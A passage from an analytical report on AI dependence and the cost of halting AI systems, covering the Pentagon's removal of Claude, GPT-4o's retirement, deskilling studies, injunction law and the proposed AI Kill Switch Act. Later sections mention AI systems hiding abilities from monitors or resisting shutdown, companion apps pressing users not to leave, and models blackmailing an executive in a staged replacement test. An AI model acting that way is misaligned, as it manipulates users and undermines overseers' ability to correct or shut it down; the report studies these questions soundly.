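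Workers' reports suggest that what AI saves them is growing by 20 to 33 percent a year across the American economy. At 20 percent, C would double in a year only if the share that fallbacks cannot recover rose by about two-thirds, for example from 10 to 17 percent. That could be happening in some occupations, but there is little sign of it in the employment figures for the whole economy. Yearly doubling is more plausible at the AI companies, where agents' success rates on some research tasks have doubled in seven months.

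## Whether users can go back to working without a system

Taking an AI system away makes it easier to see how well people could cope without it. In 2026, for example, the US government ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products, including the Claude models.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the US military's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were already available on unclassified systems. Claude's developer, Anthropic, wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon refused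 to let a supplier restrict lawful uses of what it called a critical capability.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months to stop because the technology was already embedded in military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries. The formal designation followed on 5 March.

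A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including those in systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that contractors had to do the same in their defense work. Davies alone could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative.

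The deadline then slipped to 29 September. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September, but on 2 April Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the count. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that the Air Force didn't issue its own order, less than a page long, until 21 May. The Air Force's research laboratory asked contractors on 9 July to list, by 1 August, every use of Anthropic's products. Even the list was difficult to compile, because software companies build on each other's products and a contractor may not know which of its programs rely on Claude.

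Many of the people who used Claude did not want to lose it. Staff told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the move away from it while still building automated tasks with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Other staff obeyed and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

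A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that it was simple to remove one model and install another. Security reviews and retraining take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to trust machines too much, worried that users who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones. Disruption would be greatest for the people who had built the most around Claude.

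In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products that the military was using in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps acted sooner, with a colonel saying on 20 March that it would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*). On 1 May, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). Later that month, the Pentagon was testing OpenAI's and Google's models with heavy AI users in five regional commands, according to The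 Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying Maven had moved "months ago." A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the first order.

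### How far to trust the official account

Michael did not say what the 90 percent referred to. If he meant 90 percent of systems, the remaining tenth could have included the hardest to replace. He had also led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to make the move sound easy. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. In the spring, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both accounts could be right, since the models changed in between, but nobody has published a comparison of how much work the staff got done before and after the switch.

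The accounts of Maven are also hard to reconcile. Reuters' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform, because it relied on prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Michael described that work as long finished. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the late finish of Claude's removal to its presence in several systems and lists Maven among its main uses. If Maven did move months earlier, something else delayed the end of the removal. The summary puts the delay at about two months past the end of August, although the dates imply closer to five weeks.

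One part of the Pentagon was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old ones. In April, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Michael expected rivals to release models of similar ability every month or two, so the agency may not have needed Mythos for long. But a rule that exempts activities with no viable alternative lets a system stay where people depend on it most. That is tolerable in a dispute over contract terms, but if the model were dangerous, it might do the most harm in the exempt activities.

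### What this removal shows about a halt

The Pentagon's experience supports the view that large organizations can replace an AI system, even when it is the only one on their most sensitive networks. The Pentagon did so during a war and against the wishes of many users. The forecasts of 12 to 18 months were too pessimistic for the department as a whole, though some replacements may still have been awaiting full certification.

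The way the military used Claude made it easier to remove. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an agent, sitting on top of existing software and unable to launch a weapon. Staff who had used Claude to build agents and automate tasks resisted the removal more and had more to rebuild. As the military adopts more agents, removing the next system may be harder, even if the military keeps several suppliers. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the solution was to have several.

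Seven months would also be a long time to leave a dangerous system running. Suppose such a system is equally likely to do its damage in any of the next 12 months and remains dangerous until the last copy is gone. If removing it today would have a 0.8 probability of preventing the harm, removing it after seven months would have a probability of only 0.33. With C at 5 and L at 100, the evidence threshold rises from 6.25 to 15 percent. The Pentagon could have moved faster by accepting more disruption, but it had no need to, because its complaint was that Claude came with too many restrictions. It kept using Claude against Iran during the removal.

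The case provides very little evidence of how disruptive halting AI would be, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to take over the work. The staff who returned to Excel came closest to experiencing a halt. Their complaints suggest that they could still do the work, though more slowly. However, they worked this way for a few months while waiting for another model, and others in the same building still had AI.

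For targeting, the difference would be much larger. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, using AI for analysis that used to take people days. Without any AI, it would need many more analysts or have to strike fewer targets, and the cost of replacing Claude with ChatGPT doesn't include either effect. How much these effects mattered would depend partly on whether the other side had also stopped using AI.

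A Pentagon official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The government systems also had AI, but users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The 12-fold difference is therefore between well-connected and poorly connected AI, and working with no AI at all might be slower still.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

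Some people who could easily do without a system still refuse to give it up. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Many users treated GPT-4o as a friend, partner or therapist, and they protested on Reddit and X that the new model was cold. Others had built working routines around it. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

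On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Users signed petitions and campaigned online under the slogan "keep4o," but this time OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface for a while.

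GPT-5 was an adequate replacement by any test of ability, so the usual argument about substitutes implies that removing GPT-4o should have done almost no harm. It did much more harm to people attached to GPT-4o's manner. The first removal also came without notice and affected everyone at once. By the second removal, six months later, most people had moved to newer models by choice. Those who remained were probably the most attached, so each may have lost more, but there were far fewer of them.

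The GPT-4o case does not show that users' attachment can stop a company from withdrawing a dangerous model. OpenAI gave no safety reason for the removal in August, and restoring the model was a cheap way to keep paying customers. In January it cited low use, although several families had by then sued the company over suicides that they blamed partly on GPT-4o. The case does suggest that a company can reduce this kind of dependence by running the old and new models side by side for some months, but it would not have that time in an emergency.

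### Do people lose the skill?

If AI were halted, people would have to rely on their own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI erodes an established skill. The researchers studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths during the procedure. The doctors then used the AI for some patients and not for others, so the researchers could compare their unassisted colonoscopies in the three months after its introduction with those in the three months before.

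Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, when working without the AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies at the centers rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have differed. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below their unassisted rate before it arrived. Lost skill could explain this only if the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for. A change in patients or workload seems at least as likely to explain part of the drop.

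If the whole drop were lost skill, it would greatly raise the cost of a halt. Suppose a hospital's doctors could recover 90 percent of an AI system's value by working unaided. If they then lost about a fifth of their ability, they could recover only about 71 percent. The unrecoverable part would rise from 10 percent to 29 percent, so C would nearly triple even though the doctors were still fairly good at their jobs.

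Randomized experiments give firmer results, but mostly about people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent and the tutor version by 127 percent. All the students then took exams without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as those who had practiced without it.

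A smaller trial found something similar among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those given an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who just had it do the work.

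AI can also help people learn. Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, randomly assigned people to practice writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who practiced with the tool put in less effort but wrote better letters on a later test without AI, and again a day later. Being shown an AI-written example helped about as much as using the tool, which suggests that people learned from seeing good work. Cover letters are short and people can copy their style, so the result may not apply to skills that take years to acquire.

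These trials give better support for a slow loss of skill, in which experienced staff keep most of their ability while newcomers never acquire it, than for the claim that everyone who uses AI forgets how to work without it. If so, today's radiologists and programmers could take over if AI were halted next year, but not if it were halted in 20 years. None of the four studies tested how quickly people recover their skills after AI is gone. A doctor who has become a little careless may need only a few weeks of practice, whereas somebody who never learned to read a scan needs years of training.

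### A model of lost capability

*The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, makes the strongest claim about recovery. It argues that once AI becomes good enough, people's capability collapses suddenly and almost permanently. The model tracks human capability, H, from 0 to 1, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D. Capability changes according to

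dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which proceeds at rate α and only on the share of work that people still do themselves, 1 − D. People learn faster if they already know something, and learning slows as they approach full capability. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again. The second term is forgetting, which proceeds at rate β and grows with delegation.

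If α and β are both 0.1 a month and capability is 0.8, people who delegate a tenth of their work gain about 0.007 of capability a month, while those who delegate half lose about 0.03.

Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄.

Here K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K exceeds H, at a speed set by γ. They also copy each other. The strength of this effect is δ, which multiplies D̄, the average level of delegation around them. Delegation lowers H, which widens the gap between K and H and leads to more delegation.

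When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes, and which one a society reaches depends on where it starts. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything.

#### The threshold near 0.85

The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people rather than directly from the equations. In the equations, full independence becomes unstable only when K reaches 1, but random variation in the simulations can push individuals into dependence at lower values. Long-run capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but fell to 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park, Kim and Han place the threshold where capability falls most steeply, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 as they varied their assumptions.

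The paper estimates where real AI stands by dividing a model's score on each of four tests by the score of human experts, then averaging the results. The tests cover general knowledge, short programming problems, medical licensing and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57, GPT-4 0.86 and GPT-4.1 0.96, so AI would have crossed the threshold in March 2023 with GPT-4. But passing a medical exam is very different from doing a doctor's work, and the paper acknowledges that its figures are upper bounds. GPT-4's bar exam score is also disputed. If it was as low as one critic estimates, GPT-4's average drops to 0.83, which is below the threshold.

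#### The data behind it

The forgetting rates have a weak basis too. The authors fitted β separately to four findings, each of which supplies a single number. They treated the Turkish students' 17 percent as a loss that built up over four sessions and got a rate of 0.047 a session. However, each session ended with its own exam, and the students were learning, not forgetting. They got 0.02 a week from the Polish colonoscopies by assuming that lost skill caused the entire drop.

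For navigation, the paper turned a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30 percent over three years. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, not the size of a decline. This one comes from a follow-up by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) that retested only 13 people. For pilots, the paper treated the 38 percent who failed basic tasks in a simulator as a 38 percent loss of average capability, but a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little. The equation was bound to fit, as the paper concedes, because each field had only one number to match and one rate that could be adjusted to match it.

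Their main test uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation and compares it with mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The 102 data points cover 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the data don't cover generative AI. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell 28 points, from 500 to 472. Of that drop, 17 points came between 2018 and 2022, a period that included pandemic school closures.

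The model explains 94.6 percent of the variation in the scores. Two simpler models explain slightly more, but they use 16 and 30 parameters instead of three. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and where lower is better, the three-parameter model scores 521 and the others score 541 and 547. This advantage may not be real, because the equations also need a starting capability for each country, since Finland and Indonesia, for example, did not begin at the same level. If the 15 starting values count as parameters, the model's score rises by about 69, making it the worst of the three.

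The paper says the evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the threshold or the two stable outcomes. It calls the threshold a hypothesis that researchers would have to test by following people for years. That is a fair description of the threshold, but the paper overstates the evidence for the forgetting rates.

#### How permanent is the loss?

The claim that matters most for a halt is that people could not recover even if AI disappeared. The paper estimates that relearning a lost skill takes around 1/(αε), and states that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But under the paper's own equation, if a halt sets D to zero, a population with no skill regains half of its capability after about 4.6/α. With α at 0.1 a month, that is just under four years, compared with 83 years by the 1/(αε) estimate. Learning is slow only at the very beginning, because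 each bit of recovered skill speeds up further learning.

Their sensitivity test also supports this. When they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time fell from 77.8 to 28 units, a factor of 2.8. If recovery time were 1/(αε), it would have fallen by a factor of 25.

The model better supports Lambiotte's narrower conclusion, that people who are free to keep using AI may not choose to relearn the skill. A halt would force them to relearn it, but four years would still be a long time for a hospital to go without radiologists. Relearning could take even longer if the people who used to teach radiologists had retired, which the model doesn't account for because it assumes that people always learn at the same speed.

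#### Reserving some work for people

The paper also simulates a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, reserving 20 percent of tasks raised long-run capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper describes this as preserving 92 percent more capability, which is correct, but people still end up with less than a third of full capability.

The table shows what this would mean for the invented hospital if AI does work worth $100,000 a month and the staff could recover a fraction H of that value.

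| Share of tasks reserved for people | Long-run capability (H) | Cost of a halt per month (C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | $84,100 |
| 10% | 0.218 | $78,200 |
| 20% | 0.305 | $69,500 |
| 30% | 0.418 | $58,200 |
| 40% | 0.528 | $47,200 |

Reserving a fifth of the work lowers C, and with it the evidence threshold, by about 17 percent. The hospital would have to reserve about two-fifths to lower C by nearly half.

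Such a rule also reduces output more than the paper estimates. Its estimate is a fall of about 20 percent on days without AI, or 4 percent overall if one day in five is free of it. But if people's capability is 0.305 and the AI's is 0.9, people working alone would produce only about a third as much as the AI, so output would fall by two-thirds on those days, or about 13 percent overall. The loss is much smaller for people who still have most of their skill, so a hospital would do better to introduce the rule before its staff have forgotten how to do the work.

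## Whether officials and courts ask for more evidence when a halt costs more

How well people could cope without an AI system affects whether officials halt it only if they take that into account. The arithmetic implies that they should ask for stronger evidence as C, the cost of halting, rises. But judges and officials rarely calculate thresholds, and the law may require them to apply the same standard of proof whatever the cost of halting.

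### How a US court decides on an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Suppose a patients' group asks a federal court for an injunction to stop the invented hospital from ranking emergency patients with AI until a trial can settle whether the program is unlawfully dangerous. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the group must show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) notes that the Court considered a mere possibility of irreparable harm too lenient a standard.

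Dependence affects both the balance of hardships and the public interest. The hospital's overtime is a hardship, and longer waits for other patients bear on the public interest. The case for leaving the service running is stronger when more people would lose it.

In *Winter*, losses of this kind decided the outcome. Environmental groups had won an injunction that required the Navy, among other things, to shut off its sonar in training whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions because it thought the need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals. It did not decide whether the groups were likely to win, so a stronger legal claim would not have helped them.

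Dependent users also came up in a patent dispute over BlackBerry, an early email phone, when the Justice Department asked the court to protect service for government workers if it granted an injunction. BlackBerry's maker settled for $612.5 million in 2006, before the judge ruled, so the case doesn't show how much weight the court would have given those users.

Some courts use a sliding scale, on which strong evidence can make up for a less favorable balance of harms. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner expressed this as a formula. A court should grant the injunction if

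P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H₁ is the plaintiff's harm if the court refuses the injunction, and H₂ is the defendant's harm if the court grants it. This means that P must exceed H₂/(H₁ + H₂).

The table assumes that an injunction would spare the plaintiff 80 units of harm, the value of qL in the earlier examples. It also treats the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial as the chance that the system is dangerous.

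| Cost of halting (C) | Probability needed if the whole cost falls on the supplier | Probability needed if it falls on users |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9% | 10% |
| 40 | 33% | 50% |
| 80 | 50% | 100% |

Posner's formula counts the supplier's loss only if the injunction was a mistake, because a company has no right to earn money from an unlawful product. Users lose the service either way, and if a court counts their loss in full as part of the public interest, the threshold is again C/(qL). Users' losses could therefore make a system indispensable, though the supplier's lost income never could. Appeals courts disagree about whether *Winter* still allows a sliding scale, and judges rarely put numbers on these harms.

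### When an agency acts first

Courts order a minority of halts. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and found 241 in which somebody stopped the system. Agencies ordered 58 of those stops and courts ordered 41. Agencies in many fields can order a halt immediately and defend it in court afterward. If the company seeks an injunction against the agency, it has to pass the four-part test, so the burden falls on whoever wants the system running again.

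In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. Airlines lost money, but they could fly other aircraft. When regulators recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over a driver-assistance feature, the company updated the software and the cars stayed on the road. Regulators may have been more reluctant to take away cars that people needed every day, but the fact that a software fix was available could explain the difference just as well.

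A broad halt is easier to challenge than a narrow one. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. According to Perez, a district court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The judge also considered the damage to the Gulf economy and the country's energy supply. A government that halted all frontier AI because one model had proved dangerous would face the same objection, and would need evidence that the other models shared the fault. But the Interior Department then issued a second moratorium with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the district court's injunction.

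The US government has already caused one shutdown of leading AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method.

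The government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it acted against Fable 5, so the public evidence was thin. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, so few customers had probably come to depend on it. This fits the prediction that officials ask for less evidence when a halt costs less, although nothing published shows that the low cost influenced them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework determines when the government may take such action or what standard it must meet. When the Pentagon removed Claude, its staff's dependence on Claude affected the timetable and the exemptions, but there is no sign that anyone asked for more evidence.

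### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026 to replace such improvisation. The bill went to the House Committee on Homeland Security and has not become law. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company that operates them earns at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the systems down. The secretary of homeland security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling a system, suspending it, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

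The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario," in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

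Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's text is broader because it doesn't require the goal to be risky. A large model that marked waiting patients as seen in order to shorten a hospital's queue would count as a loss of control, and so would one that pursued a harmless goal of its own.

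The bill sets no standard of proof for the secretary's determination, but it requires an incident to have already happened outside structured testing, so even a very strong warning would not be enough. Its supporters sometimes describe a wider power. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill mentions credible risk only in its instructions for writing rules about shutdown capability. The secretary probably couldn't have used the emergency power against Fable 5, since finding a way around a model's safeguards is not one of the four qualifying incidents.

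The secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the capability rules, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat this duty. It says an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident," which refers to the danger, not to what users would lose if the model were halted. On its face, then, the clause would require the same evidence to halt a model that nobody needs as one that many hospitals depend on.

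A secretary could still hesitate to shut down the second model, since the bill says the secretary "may" issue an order. Dependence could also matter on appeal. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days. The request to the secretary would not suspend the order, but the court could suspend it. The usual test for doing so resembles the one for an injunction and includes harm to others and the public interest. Only the company has these rights of appeal under the bill. The hospitals that use its model are entitled only to notice.

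### Anthropic's draft bill

Under a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The test as reported doesn't include the harm of stopping the model, though a judge might weigh that harm anyway. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic later promised to revise wording that would have overridden some state laws, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

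Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this test would allow the government to act before any harm had occurred, but it could be very demanding. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 and a halt 40, with q at 0.8. A halt is then worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds 0.5 percent. If a judge read the test as requiring a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the government would need a probability 100 times as high. C could grow almost 100-fold before the arithmetic required a higher probability than the law already did. The word "imminent" would also exclude a slow loss of human influence, the kind of harm for which dependence most easily makes a system indispensable.

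### Objections to loosely defined powers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names the official in charge, but it is less clear what an order would shut off, because one model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. The objection is strongest on when a shutdown is justified, because "loss of control" is a broad term and the Act sets no standard of proof.

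Ibrahim (2026) makes a related complaint in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, calling the shutdown power sweeping and expecting serious costs for competition and security. Those costs would be part of C, which the secretary would have no explicit duty to weigh before giving an order.

Lieu answers that the government already shuts models down, with even fewer rules. He argues that in June officials had to use a trade law that defined no risk thresholds and offered no option milder than a worldwide shutdown. He adds that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedures. This is a good argument for having a statute and for the bill's milder measures, but it doesn't justify leaving out a standard of proof, which Congress could add without weakening the rest of the bill.

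Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers with reliable controls will release products faster and win customers in more sensitive fields, much as brakes let cars go fast. If Beall is right, a law that makes shutdown technically easier would also increase dependence on AI, giving officials more reason not to order a shutdown.

### Banks that were hard to prosecute

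Officials have occasionally admitted that dependence made them reluctant to act. In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some banks had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them," because criminal charges might damage the national or even the world economy. Three months earlier, instead of prosecuting HSBC over money laundering, the Justice Department had let the bank pay $1.9 billion and accept an outside monitor. In May 2013, Holder told a House committee that his remark had been misconstrued. He said that no bank was too big to jail and that the department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

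Both statements can be true if dependence affected the decision to bring charges but not the standard of proof. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee supports Holder's first account. It found that the department's leaders, concerned about the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge HSBC. More evidence might not have changed the leaders' minds, since they were worried about the consequences of a prosecution, not about losing the case.

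The precedent applies to AI in that an official with enough proof to act may still decline if too many people depend on the target. But prosecutors were punishing past conduct, so a fine with a monitor was a reasonable substitute for a trial. A fine would not make a dangerous model safer. The banks' later history is more encouraging than Holder's remark. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade taxes, and regulators let it keep operating in New York. Prosecutors were able to convict a large bank once a conviction no longer meant closing it. The closest equivalent for AI would be removing a dangerous model while its customers moved to another.

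### A fixed standard or a moving one

The written standard of proof mostly stays the same however much a halt would cost, though the cost can influence whether anyone acts on it. Preliminary injunctions are the main exception, because courts weigh the harms to each side, and under a sliding scale that balance explicitly changes how much evidence they need. Elsewhere, vaguer wording can leave room to consider cost. A South Korean law that Perez describes lets agencies demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but excuses anyone with "good cause" to refuse. A hospital could argue that it has good cause because its patients would die without the system.

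Legislators can require judges to ignore cost, but they can also make exceptions later. In 1978, the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The dam was nearly finished and had cost more than $100 million, but the Court held that the Endangered Species Act did not allow judges to weigh that cost against protecting the fish. Congress exempted the dam the following year. Congress could also make an exception to a strict rule for halting AI if a halt closed hospitals in every member's district.

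These cases show that dependence can affect a decision, but they are too few to show how often it does. A better test would compare how often authorities stop systems that many people depend on with how often they stop others. Perez makes a similar comparison by autonomy, finding that 32 percent of the systems that acted largely on their own were stopped, compared with 18 percent of those that did not act on their own. Repeating this comparison with a measure of what users stood to lose would show whether officials become less likely to stop a system as C rises.

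## Whether present AI systems encourage reliance on themselves

An official deciding whether to halt an AI system would want to know if the system had worked to make itself hard to halt. If it had, it is probably misaligned, so the discovery would raise p, the probability of danger, and would also explain part of C, the cost of halting. Researchers have found many ways chatbots encourage reliance, but most of them could be explained just as well by the product being helpful, or by the company wanting to keep its customers, as by the system trying to make itself hard to halt.

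Three tests help to separate these explanations. The behavior should make people rely more on the system, serve no task that the user set, and increase when the system expects to be replaced. Suppose the invented hospital's coding agent writes a billing program that nobody else can maintain. This makes the hospital rely more on the agent, and if the staff asked for readable code, it serves no task they set. The agent may simply be careless, but that becomes a poor explanation if the code gets harder to read after the agent learns that a rival model will replace it next month.

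If a system encourages reliance more after it learns of plans to replace it, the replacement test provides good evidence of a motive. A steady rate is only weak evidence against one, because a system that builds reliance on purpose has reason to start before anyone talks of replacing it, so its behavior might not change when it learns of the plans.

| Finding | Raises reliance on the system? | Serves no task the user set? | Increases with expected replacement? |
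|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants give answers to students who asked only for guidance | Probably | Yes | Not tested |
| Companion apps press users not to leave | Probably | Yes | Not tested |
| Chatbots accept close relationships or script personal decisions | Probably | No, users usually ask for this | Not tested |
| Models choose AI-written text over human-written text | Only on AI in general | Usually | Not tested |
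| Models blackmail an executive in a staged test | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these findings passes all three tests. Only one study varied the threat of replacement, and it did not measure reliance.

### What chatbots do in tests

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 language models support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape the future by acting. Each model received 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviors. One language model wrote the requests, and another graded each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting for faults.

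In tests of one behavior, simulated students asked for help working something out without being told the answer. One student wanted to know why adding variables to a statistical model kept lowering a measure of how well it fit the data. A chatbot that replied with questions and a small experiment to try got 10 points, while another that explained the answer got none. The average score for this behavior was 33.5 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62 percent, and GPT-5 scored 43 percent. The typical reply gave a long explanation and then the answer.

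Giving the answer passes the test about the user's task, because the student had asked the chatbot not to. It probably raises reliance too, since the Turkish students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did badly in exams without it. But Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that models do this simply because developers train them to answer questions correctly. A model trained that way will give answers whether or not anyone plans to replace it.

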